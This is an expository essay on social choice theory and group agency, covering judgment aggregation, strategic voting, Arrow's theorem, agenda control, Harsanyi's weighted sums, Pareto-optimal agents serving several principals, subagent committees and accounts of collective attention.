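List and Pettit conclude in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgment on a statement can't in general be a function of its members' judgments on that statement. They use this to argue that some groups are agents over and above their members, though critics reply that members can vote strategically.

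A group can avoid the dilemma if its members can be lined up from left to right so that, for every statement, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the middle one is in the majority on every question, so the majority's views are that person's views and must be consistent. Discussion may help to bring members' views into this pattern, but no group can count on it. The climate experts can't line up this way, because each of them disagrees with both of the others on one question and so would have to stand at an end of the line.

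A group can also require more than a simple majority. With three linked questions, any threshold above two thirds prevents a contradiction. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each statement the group accepts, so at least one member accepts them all, and because that member's judgments are consistent, the group's are too. But the climate panel, which divides two to one on every question, would reach no judgment on any of them. List and Pettit think most groups with such a rule could not get much done.

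### Strategic voting

All of this assumes that members report their judgments honestly, which they may not do if they care about the result. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List give the example of a university committee that should grant tenure only if the candidate is good at both teaching and research. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, another only at teaching, and another only at research. If the committee votes on these two premises, each gets a majority and the candidate gets tenure. But the member who admires only her research can prevent this by voting against the research as well, which then loses its majority. The member who admires only her teaching could do the same with teaching. If the committee votes only on tenure, nobody who cares about that decision can gain by lying.

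Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a vote, which depends only on the voting rule, from the incentive to do so, which depends on what members want. A member who cares about the committee's stated reasons, for example, may be unwilling to condemn good research just to block a promotion. If all the members care only about the final decision, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion lead to the same result in equilibrium, where no member can do better by changing only their own vote. The choice between the two procedures may therefore matter less than it seems when members don't much care how the committee justifies its decision.

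Averages are especially easy to manipulate. Suppose three people's honest estimates of some quantity are 10, 20 and 60, which average 30. The person who believes it is 60 can raise the average to 60 by reporting 150. If the group uses the median instead, its estimate stays at 20 whatever number above 20 she reports. She can change it only by reporting a number below 20, which moves the estimate further from what she believes.

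Dietrich and List (2026) show that a rule which accepts every combination of consistent judgments can prevent this sort of manipulation only if it has two features. The group's answer to a question must depend only on members' answers to that question, and it must not change when one more member comes to agree with it. Averaging lacks the second feature. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but it rises if a member who said 10 switches to 15.

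Both features are among the conditions of their impossibility theorem for numerical estimates. So when three or more questions are linked, no rule can prevent manipulation while also accepting all consistent judgments, always giving consistent answers, treating members equally and being neutral between any two positions that divide the group. Taking the median on each question prevents manipulation, but it can give inconsistent answers, as the GDP example shows.

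Voting on premises restores consistency but makes manipulation possible again. Suppose the economic panel multiplies its median estimates of productivity and employment to get a GDP of 2,756 billion, which expert 1 thinks is too low. Expert 1 believes there will be 25 million workers but could report 27.4 million. That would raise the median from 26 million to 27.4 million and the panel's GDP estimate to about 2,900 billion, which matches expert 1's own. Expert 1 would consider the panel's new employment figure less accurate, so misreporting makes sense only if expert 1 cares more about GDP. Expert 1 would also need a fair idea of what the others will report.

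### Getting the answer right

Honest members can reach consistent judgments that are false. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote on a yes-or-no question can be much more reliable than the individual voters. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. The majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

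Dietrich and List extend this result to the median and to any number of linked questions. They count people as competent if each has a less than 50% chance of guessing too low and a less than 50% chance of guessing too high. Someone who is too low 45% of the time, too high 45% of the time and exactly right only 10% of the time would qualify, yet the median of 1,001 independent guesses by such people would be exactly right more than 99% of the time. Since the true answers to linked questions are consistent with each other, a large enough group of this kind would also be very unlikely to contradict itself.

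Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. Members of a panel talk to one another, read the same reports and can all be misled by the same evidence. (AI agents that run on the same model are likely to share mistakes for a similar reason.) Dietrich and List therefore prove a weaker theorem, in which members only tend to be competent. A member's chance of avoiding an error in a given direction may fall below one half in some situations, but it is at least as likely to exceed one half by the same amount. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but normally only up to a limit. For example, if the evidence on a yes-or-no question makes each member more likely to be wrong than right in one case out of ten, even a very large group will be right only about nine times out of ten.

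The median has other advantages over the average. A majority of the members will always think that it isn't too high, and a majority will think that it isn't too low. Absurd answers also affect it less. If one of Galton's 800 visitors had written down a million pounds, the average would have risen by about 1,250 pounds and the median would hardly have moved. The median requires only that the possible answers have an order, so a panel can take the median of exam grades or of verdicts like "likely" and "very unlikely", which have no average. Even when the answers are numbers, the average can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, such as whether experts measure an earthquake's severity on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale.

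The average of a group's estimates is more precise than the median when people's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and a group of honest colleagues with no wild guessers may have little reason to avoid it. If everyone tends to guess too high, an estimate somewhat below the median will be more accurate than either. But a group often can't tell in advance how its members' errors are distributed or whether someone is exaggerating, and in that case the median is the safer choice.

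## How several agents' priorities are combined into one order

The ox at Galton's fair had a true weight, so the visitors' errors in guessing it could cancel out. Priorities often have no correct order, because people who disagree about what their group should do first may all have the facts right but care about different things. In that case, no rule for combining their priorities can be better than another at finding the right answer, so the choice between rules depends on what is fair and on whether anyone can compare how much different people care.

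### Majority cycles

Suppose three trustees of a small museum each rank the same three tasks for the coming year: repairing the roof (A), cataloguing the collection (B) and raising money (C).

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee 1 | A | B | C |
| Trustee 2 | B | C | A |
| Trustee 3 | C | A | B |

Trustees 1 and 3 put the roof above the catalogue, trustees 1 and 2 put the catalogue above fundraising, and trustees 2 and 3 put fundraising above the roof. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle, so whichever task the museum does first, a majority would prefer to start with a different one.

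Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It closely resembles the discursive dilemma, but involves rankings instead of yes-or-no judgments. If every ranking were equally likely, three voters with three options would produce a cycle one time in eighteen. Real preferences aren't random, so that figure is only a rough guide. When a cycle does occur, majority votes can't reveal an order of priorities for the trustees as a group, even though each trustee has a clear one.

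### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow, while a graduate student, asked whether some other rule would better combine each member's ranking of the options into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions such a rule might have to meet.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining members' rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of the following conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings the members have (unrestricted domain). It must always return a ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles (social ordering). If every member prefers one option to another, the group must too (weak Pareto). No member's preferences may always become the group's regardless of what the others prefer (nondictatorship). The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how the members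 rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

One standard proof uses the trustees' cycle. Call a set of members decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever all of them do. By weak Pareto, the whole membership is decisive. Take any decisive set of two or more people and split it into two parts, G and H. Suppose everyone in G ranks the options ABC, everyone in H ranks them BCA, and everyone else ranks them CAB. Everyone in the decisive set prefers B to C, so the group does too. If the group also prefers A to C, G has prevailed against everybody else, since all the others prefer C to A. If it doesn't, it ranks C at least level with A, so it must prefer B to A, and H has prevailed against everybody else.

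By independence, whichever part prevailed on that pair of options would still prevail whatever anyone thought of the third. A further step extends this to every pair, which makes the smaller set decisive. Repeating the argument shrinks the set until it contains only one person, who is therefore a dictator.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but many groups will never face the difficult ones. Some political theorists, following William Riker, therefore seem to have gone too far in concluding that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa ranks it hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks it cold, warm, hot; and Baby ranks it warm, hot, cold. The options lie along a line, and each bear likes them less the further they are from its favourite.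 Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences of this kind, majority voting never produces a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins, which here is warm porridge. A roof, a catalogue and a fundraising drive don't fall along a line so naturally.

Another option is to weaken one of the other conditions by requiring the group's strict preferences to be transitive, but not its ties. A group that prefers A to B and B to C must then still prefer A to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules that meet this weaker condition and the remaining ones give some set of members control whenever they agree, and give each of them a veto when they disagree.

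Many clubs use the Borda count, which drops independence. With four candidates, a voter's first choice gets four points, the second three, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates ABCD and two rank them BACD. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. But if the first voter moves B to the bottom, B's total falls to 9 and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. The first voter can therefore get A elected by lying, an objection to which Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. This also shows why independence is attractive.

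Members could also grade the options instead of ranking them, with words such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor". If the number of members is odd, ordering the options by their median grades meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his framework had left this possibility out. But the method works only if members mean much the same thing by each grade, because an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies when their standards may differ widely.

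### Choosing the order of the votes

Trustees whose preferences form a cycle still have to choose which task to do first. They might vote on two of the tasks and then put the winner against the third. Suppose the roof beats the catalogue, the catalogue beats fundraising, and fundraising beats the roof. If they begin with the roof against the catalogue, the roof wins and then loses to fundraising. Whichever pair they begin with, the task brought in last wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can pick the winner by setting the order of the votes.

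*Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) shows that if voters vote sincerely, a computer can quickly find an order for considering the options that makes a given one win, or establish that there is none. This holds for two common procedures, even when there are many options.

Voters can also think ahead. If the roof faces the catalogue first, trustee 1, who puts fundraising last, can see that the roof would win this vote but lose the next one to fundraising. So trustee 1 votes for the catalogue, which beats the roof and then beats fundraising. A chair who expects this and wants fundraising to come first can begin with the catalogue against fundraising instead. Trustees who think ahead will see that the catalogue would then lose to the roof, so they are in effect choosing between the roof and fundraising, and a majority prefers fundraising.

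With more options, foresight can protect voters against a chair who has to announce the whole schedule in advance. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that foresight often fails to protect them against a chair who can wait for each result before making the next proposal. In the paper's example, the chair ranks four policies, from best to worst, as w, x, y and z. Policy z is already in place, and the chair can make three proposals, each of which replaces the current policy if a majority votes for it.

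| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The chair can get x at best if the schedule is fixed in advance. If she can choose proposals as she goes, she proposes y, then x, then w, and all three pass. In the last round, voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x. In the second round, everyone knows that accepting x will lead to w, and that if they keep y, the chair will propose x again and it will pass. So they are choosing between w and x, and a majority prefers w. The first vote comes down to the same choice, because accepting y leads to w and rejecting it leads to x. The group ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z, the policy they started with.

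Ali and colleagues prove that the chair always gets her favourite policy, given enough rounds, if for every other policy there is an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. In standard models, this condition nearly always holds when policies differ in three or more ways, and it holds whenever the chair can attach payments to her proposals. The result assumes that one person makes all the proposals, everybody knows everybody's preferences, and there is a deadline. The chair has much less power in models where a group can reopen the question forever.

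### Priorities as weights

A ranking doesn't show how much more a person cares about one task than another. Suppose that the following year each trustee divides one unit of effort among the same three tasks.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Trustee 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Trustee 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
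| Median | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.05 |

B has the highest average share, although no trustee puts it first. A majority vote puts A above B, since trustees 1 and 3 both give A the larger share. A also has the highest median share, but the medians add up to 1.05, so they aren't a division of one unit.

The trustees could divide each median by 1.05 so that the shares add up to one, which gives about 0.48, 0.43 and 0.10 after rounding. But the median's main attraction was that no majority thinks it too high or too low, and the division removes this advantage. For each of A, B and C, two of the three trustees now think the share is too low.

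Another option is what Dietrich and List call a distance-based rule, which picks the division closest overall to the members' own. If distance is the sum of the differences on each task, the divisions of trustees 1 and 3 tie. Each is at a total distance of 1.00 from the other two trustees' divisions, and no division does better. The tie also includes divisions that nobody proposed, such as 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so the trustees would need another rule to choose among the tied divisions. Squaring the differences removes the tie, but the rule then gives the same result as averaging.

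The average and the majority vote rank A and B differently because only the average counts strength of concern. Trustee 2 gives B a lead of 0.40 over A, while trustees 1 and 3 give A leads of 0.05 and 0.10. In the average, trustee 2's large difference outweighs the two small ones. That makes sense only if a difference of 0.10 means as much coming from one trustee as from another. A majority vote ignores the sizes, so a trustee who slightly prefers the roof cancels out one who thinks repairing it would be a waste of a year. This avoids comparing the trustees' feelings, but it discards information that they might all think relevant.

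The median needs something in between. To find the middle figure for the roof, we need to know that trustee 1's 0.50 is higher than trustee 2's 0.05, but not by how much. A given figure must therefore mean the same thing whichever trustee gives it, but the sizes of the gaps between figures don't need to be meaningful.

Even this much may not be true of the trustees. Each had one unit to divide, so the figures show how a trustee's concerns compare with one another, but not how much that trustee cares about the museum overall. A small figure might also mean that a task is quick rather than unimportant. If the aim is to settle how the staff spend their time, none of this may matter much, and the average is a reasonable compromise between the three proposals. But the average is misleading if it is read as a measure of how much the trustees care.

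Arrow thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences made no sense, which is why his theorem uses only rankings. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that adding information about how strong each person's preferences are doesn't remove the impossibility unless those strengths can also be compared between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that allowing such comparisons is the most promising way to escape Arrow's conclusion. People make these comparisons all the time, for example when they give up a train seat to someone who looks exhausted, but they rarely attach numbers to them.

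### Harsanyi's weighted sums

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences among gambles must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. A person's utilities are numbers assigned to the possible outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If she is indifferent between having the catalogue for certain and an even chance of the roof or the fundraising drive, the catalogue's utility is halfway between the other two.

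Suppose that every member of a group ranks gambles in this way, that the group does so as well, and that they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility then has the form

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Here U₁ is the first member's utility and w₁ is the weight on it. The condition about indifference means that the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. An even chance of two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs for each member, and it must also be halfway between them for the group. A weighted sum has this property, and a rule such as multiplying the utilities together doesn't.

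The economist Peter Diamond objected that ranking a group's gambles this way gives no weight to whether each person has a fair chance. If two people need the same indivisible dose of medicine equally badly, an equally weighted sum is the same whether they toss a coin for it or one of them simply gets it.

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't supply the weights, and different weights can lead to different outcomes. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them has a utility of 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for all of it. If the weights add up to one and Alice's is between one third and two thirds, the weighted sum is highest when each gets half. If Alice's weight is more than two thirds, she gets everything.

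Equal weights have no fixed meaning until the two people's utilities are measured in a common unit. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten would describe the same preferences, yet with equal weights, giving her the whole cake would now score 150 and sharing it only 110. Setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 would provide a common unit, but it would count one person's mild wish for cake as equal to another's hunger. Harsanyi's theorem therefore gives the form of the answer, a weighted sum, but the group still has to decide how much each member counts.

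### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. When people's beliefs differ, it can be a mistake to follow even a unanimous preference.

In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) use an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. Both have a utility of 0 under the status quo. Depending on how international events turn out, the reform would lead either to Ann gaining 30 and Bob losing 70, or to Ann losing 70 and Bob gaining 30.

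In a simple version of the case, Ann is 80% sure of the first outcome and Bob is 80% sure of the second. Ann's expected utility from the reform is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, and so is Bob's, so they both vote for it. But whatever happens, one of them will gain 30 and the other will lose 70, so their combined utility will fall by 40. Their agreement, which economists call spurious unanimity, exists only because they disagree about both the facts and what they want.

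Disagreement about probabilities causes trouble for Harsanyi's approach. If members have different probabilities and sufficiently varied tastes, a group that ranks gambles by expected utility can't follow every unanimous preference without ignoring the interests of some members. Kurata and Nakamura show that a similar problem can arise when people share the same uncertainty. Suppose Ann and Bob both think that the chance of some outcome could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Ann would prefer a reform if the chance is high, and Bob would prefer it if the chance is low, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good. Because their reasons are opposed, it isn't clear that the group should withhold that judgement too. If a group always defers to agreement of this kind, then in most cases it can take only one member's tastes into account.

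They propose deferring to unanimity only where members have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake. If Ann and Bob would both gain from the first outcome and both lose from the second, their agreement can't come from opposite interests. Earlier work found that when each person has a single set of probabilities, a restriction of this kind leads the group to use a weighted sum of members' utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. That seems sensible for a public body, which must live with the results of its decisions. The drawback is that the group will sometimes refuse to do what every member wants.

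### Serving people whose beliefs differ

Critch and Russell consider an agent, such as a robot or a company, that acts for two or more principals with different beliefs. They assume that the principals want a Pareto-optimal policy. This means that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, when each principal judges by their own beliefs.

Suppose that before anyone sees the cake, Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. But the robot could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

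A robot that uses fixed weights can't carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she gets the cake whatever its colour. If it is between one third and two thirds, they share it, and if it is below one third, Bob gets it. (At the borderline weights the robot can vary what it does with the colour, but one of the two still does worse than in the bet.)

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must do two things. It must use each principal's own beliefs to estimate how good an action would be for that principal. And it must multiply each principal's weight by the probability that this principal's beliefs gave to what the agent has observed. In symbols, it chooses the action with the highest value of

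w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂,

where P₁ is the probability according to principal 1 and E₁ is the utility that principal 1 would expect from the action, given those observations.

Suppose two principals start with equal weights of 0.5, and an event occurs to which the first gave a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.40 and 0.10, which become 0.80 and 0.20 when rescaled to add up to one. If a second event to which they gave the same probabilities also occurs, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. After ten such events, the second principal's weight is about one in a million. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for revising beliefs, but here it revises how much each principal's interests count. If the principals have the same beliefs, their weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's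 weighted sum.

A principal whose weight has fallen to 0.06 might well object that she needs just as much as before and has done nothing wrong except predict badly. It is hard to see why a family's robot should neglect the grandmother because she was wrong about the weather. Critch and Russell reply, in effect, that she would have chosen this policy at the outset because, judged by her own beliefs, it was better than fixed weights. But she might not stick to it afterwards, and they note that such a contract works only if the principals are still willing to uphold it once the bets are settled.

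The agreement is also an example of spurious unanimity. Before they see the cake, Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 27 from the bet, or 54 between them. But whatever the cake's colour, the bet produces a total of 30, while sharing would have produced 40. Two adults are entitled to make such a bet about a cake, but it is a worse basis for a treaty between two countries, where most of the people who would bear the loss had no part in the bet.

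Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and have finished learning from one another's disagreement. Without that assumption, the principals might have reason to misreport their beliefs, because their reports would affect how much they get.

### Committees that act only when everyone agrees

One argument for giving a group a single order of priorities is that a group without a consistent order can lose money for nothing. In an example from Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a new professor prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the professor likes better, and after three swaps the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. The museum's trustees could lose money in the same way if they settled each swap by majority vote. Arguments of this kind often end with the claim that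 any system that avoids such losses must act as if it were maximizing a single utility function.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that this doesn't follow, because a committee could also avoid losses by requiring everyone's consent. He imagines two people choosing a pizza, one of whom wants pepperoni and the other mushrooms. Starting from plain cheese, they will accept either topping, but once they have one, they won't swap it for the other.

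This committee accepts a swap only if it makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so no series of swaps can return it to where it began with less money. Yet it has no overall preference between pepperoni and mushrooms, and its choice depends on which it got first. Wentworth pointed out that a committee of this sort with enough members can represent any finite set of preferences without cycles. He thought financial markets work this way, since traders make only exchanges that suit both sides, and suggested that a human mind might too.

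In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell explain why we can't, in general, treat the committee as indifferent between the two toppings. In their example, two friends, John and David, have the following utilities.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Two people might both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If their disagreement meant that the pair was indifferent, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, which is impossible when pepperoni is better than mushroom.

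*Why Not Subagents?* mainly retracts Wentworth's earlier conclusion. Suppose that John and David expect a series of random offers to replace whatever pizza they have. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They could do better by signing a contract beforehand in which each sometimes gives up his veto. Suppose that over many evenings the contract turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and ten mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni. John and David each gain ten units of utility.

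Wentworth and Lorell use a lottery to decide who gives up which veto, with the odds set so that the two kinds of swap balance. They argue that a committee will keep making such contracts until it has a complete order of preferences and acts like a single utility maximizer. They admit that the argument is informal. It assumes that members can bind themselves and that the bargaining doesn't break down. Much as with Harsanyi's weights, it also doesn't determine which of many possible orders the committee will reach.

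In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley had already objected to the wider pattern of reasoning, pointing out that conclusions drawn from money pumps aren't theorems because they depend on assumptions that may be false. Sami Petersen then replied formally to Wentworth and Lorell in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It never picks a plan if another available plan is better by all its standards, and it chooses freely among the rest. A committee that followed this rule and could foresee an offer of anchovy followed by an offer of pepperoni would not stay with mushroom, since taking both offers leaves both members better off. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and that it can do this without completing its preferences.

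One critic replied that this only moves the problem to the start, because an agent that has chosen a plan will then behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it walks towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. This seems right about the mule's preferences, but an observer who saw only the walk couldn't tell it from a mule that prefers hay.

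If the members of a real committee can't make plans or contracts together and can only vote on each offer as it arrives, their vetoes will sometimes leave all of them worse off than necessary. Petersen's result suggests that they can avoid this by making a joint plan, without agreeing on a complete order of priorities. *Why Not Subagents?* assumes that John and David expect the same offers. If they don't, there may be no contract that both find attractive, unless they add a bet on which offers will come.

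## What it means for a group to pay attention

The museum's trustees might vote to put the roof first and then spend a year of meetings on a new logo. People would say that the board had paid no attention to the roof, despite its vote. Philosophers have written far less about what such statements mean than about group belief or group intention. A call for papers from the philosophy journal Synthese defines collective attention as the attention of a collective subject, such as a research group or a whole society. This seems different from joint attention, in which individuals attend to something together.

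Suppose the five members of the hiring committee each read the leading candidate's file at home, and each notices that her teaching record is poor. Students complained, and a colleague had to take over one of her courses. But at its first meeting the committee adopted an agenda that covers only research. Nobody mentions her teaching, because each member assumes that raising it would be out of order and that the others missed the problem. They discuss her research for two hours and vote to hire her. A year later her classes are going badly, and the dean asks whether the committee paid any attention to her teaching record.

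Most people would say that the committee didn't, even though all five of its members did. The dean's question seems to have a definite answer, and a list of what each member noticed doesn't supply it. That is a reason to look for a literal meaning before concluding that committees pay attention only metaphorically. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a similar view about belief, on which the Federal Reserve has beliefs about interest rates only in a metaphorical sense.

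### Four tests

Four features of a person's attention can serve as tests of whether a group pays attention. An attentive person selects something (selection) and therefore attends less to other things (tradeoff). What she selects affects what she does (effect), and she has some control over the selection (control).

The effect test comes from Wu's account of attention, on which people select things in order to respond to them. Watzl might reject the test, since on his theory attention organizes a person's mind whether or not she does anything as a result. The test is easier to defend for groups because, if List is right that they have little or no experience, a group's attention has little to organize except what the group does.

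The control test follows the philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings, who defines attention in *The subject of attention* (2012) as a process of mental selection within the subject's control. The test can't require a group to choose everything it attends to, since a beeping phone can grab a person's attention against their will. A group should pass if it can redirect its attention on purpose at least sometimes.

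### Adding up the members' attention

*No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) follows the theorist Yves Citton in defining collective attention as the attention that members of a community pay to the things and issues around them. The paper argues for a tax on capturing people's attention, and for that purpose it seems right to add up the attention of individual members. If an app takes an hour a day from each of a million people, they lose a million hours a day, whether or not they form a group in any interesting sense.

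The total is less useful to the dean. If each of the five members spent ten minutes at home on the teaching record, they gave it fifty minutes in total. Each member selected it and had ten minutes less for something else. But the committee had no control over those fifty minutes, and they had no effect on anything it did.

Counting only what people attend to as members of the group doesn't help the summative account here, because the five were reading the file as committee members. That restriction has some force against Fricker's dramatics society example, where people's commitments as committee members differ from their wishes as residents. Counting only what the five attended to during the meeting wouldn't help either, since they could all have spent the full two hours worrying about her teaching.

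The summative account also fails in the opposite direction. Suppose the committee's five members divide the 120 files equally, and each reads 24 and reports on the best of them. We would naturally say that the committee considered every applicant, even though only one member read each file.

### Attending as "we"

The committee might have acted differently if its members had known that they had all noticed the same thing. *Shared Worlds and Shared Minds* (Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues, 2020) offers a psychological theory of how people come to know this. In this theory, collective attention is an individual's mental state, the experience that *we* are attending to something.

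They introduce it to solve a puzzle about common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Suppose two colleagues are stuck in a long meeting, looking forward to a picnic. It starts to pour outside, and one sees the other smiling. He may not have noticed the rain, or he may be consoling her. She can take the smile as consolation only if she knows that he knows that she has seen the rain. Common knowledge would require endless further steps like this, and nobody can think through more than a few.

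Shteynberg and colleagues propose that two people watching the rain each take a shortcut by representing a single "we" that is attending to it, instead of representing "I see the rain", "he sees the rain" and "he sees that I see it". That leaves no separate point of view from which the rain might have gone unnoticed. They think this state is strongest when people receive information publicly, at the same time and among members of their own group. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to coordinate after hearing instructions over a loudspeaker than when they only knew that their partner also knew the instructions.

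This account correctly implies that the committee, as a group, was not paying attention to her teaching record. Each member assumed the others had missed it, so nobody thought "we have noticed her teaching record". The account also helps explain why five people who knew the same awkward fact did nothing about it.

Suppose one member had blurted out "But her teaching is terrible", everyone had looked up, and the chair had answered that teaching wasn't on the agenda. All five would then have been aware that they were attending to her teaching together. Someone could more easily have proposed changing the agenda, because each would have known that the others shared the worry. But if nobody did so and the vote went ahead, the dean could still complain that the committee hadn't paid attention to her teaching. The members' shared awareness would not have affected what the committee did, and the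 committee would not have controlled it, since a loud noise in the corridor could have produced the same kind of state.

The state can also be mistaken, as Shteynberg and colleagues accept. A member who joined by video might complain about the candidate's teaching without realizing that her microphone was off. She would experience "we are attending to this" while nobody else was. *In the Zeitgeist* (2026), a conference abstract, applies the theory to people who post on social media without knowing who will read them. In July 2025, a camera at a Coldplay concert caught a company's chief executive apparently having an affair, and the video went viral. Someone could post a joke about the future of stadium screens without mentioning the concert. According to the abstract, the person posting attends to the event as part of a "we", even though the post may have no audience.

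That is plausible as psychology, but it shows that the theory describes individual minds, not a group's attention. It is closer to an account of joint attention, and Shteynberg and colleagues say they are studying the mental capacities that underlie it. The committee lacked a way for one member's remark to change what the others did. *The Attention-Directing Ability of Teams* (2026) includes this in its definition of collective attention, which it treats as a capability of the whole team that depends on how well members' signals get timely and sustained responses from the others. By that standard, a committee does badly if its chair brushes off the remark.

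### Joint commitment

In a talk called "What is Collective Attention?", the philosopher Katharine Browne distinguishes the attention of structured groups, such as hiring committees, from that of unstructured ones, such as the public. For structured groups, she proposes a non-summative account based on the work of Margaret Gilbert.

Gilbert's central idea is joint commitment. When two people go for a walk together, neither may simply turn off down another street. Downes, summarizing Gilbert's view, explains that someone who wants to leave a collective action must at least tell the others and perhaps ask their permission. Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, even if none of them believes it personally. The natural extension is that a group attends to something when its members are jointly committed to attending to it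 as a body.

When the five members adopted their agenda, they committed themselves to attending to research. The committee therefore attended to the candidate's research and not to her teaching, whatever its members were thinking about individually. The account also explains why they kept quiet about her teaching. A member who raised it would have been departing from what they had all agreed to, and the others would have been entitled to object.

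Critics of Gilbert often say that what she calls group belief is acceptance rather than belief, because a group can adopt it at will and for reasons unrelated to truth. This objection has less force against group attention, because individuals can also direct their attention at will. A person can decide to listen to the rain, for example, though not normally to believe that it is raining.

A more serious problem for Browne's approach is that a group's members can be jointly committed to attending to something without the group attending to it. The committee could have resolved to give teaching its full attention and then talked about research for two hours. A person can likewise resolve to follow a lecture and then daydream through it. To pass the effect test, the account must also require that the group carry out its commitment. With that addition it does well on all four tests, since the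 members can also redirect the committee by agreeing on a different agenda.

Groups also get distracted. If committee members spend a meeting talking about nothing but a scandal in the news, the committee's attention has gone to the scandal although nobody agreed to discuss it. Gilbert's supporters could answer that people may commit themselves tacitly by joining in, which seems reasonable for five people in a room. But Browne also wants to extend the account to the public, to make sense of the complaint that society pays too much attention to celebrity gossip and too little to refugees. It is much harder to see what millions of strangers have committed themselves to, or whom one of them would let down by ignoring the gossip.

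### Procedures as a group's habits

Joint commitments can be fragile because members lose interest or leave. Kaeslin argues that a group can attend *well* only if it builds its commitments into procedures.

She begins with the commitments, which she thinks belong to roles that people take on, rather than to individuals. She calls these roles practical identities. One person may have several that conflict, as did the committee members in Fricker's dramatics society who were also residents. A university department consists of roles such as professor, graduate student and administrator, and these can carry a commitment to thorough research even after everyone who fills them has been replaced.

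In the reading of Aristotle that Kaeslin adopts, virtue takes more than commitment. Someone committed to eating healthily may still be inclined to eat sweets. She is weak-willed if she gives in and self-controlled if she resists. She has the virtue only when she has trained her inclinations to match her commitment, because only then is her behaviour really stable. A group has no appetites to train, but Kaeslin argues that its policies, rules and procedures make its behaviour stable instead, since they keep it acting on its commitment whatever its current members feel like doing.

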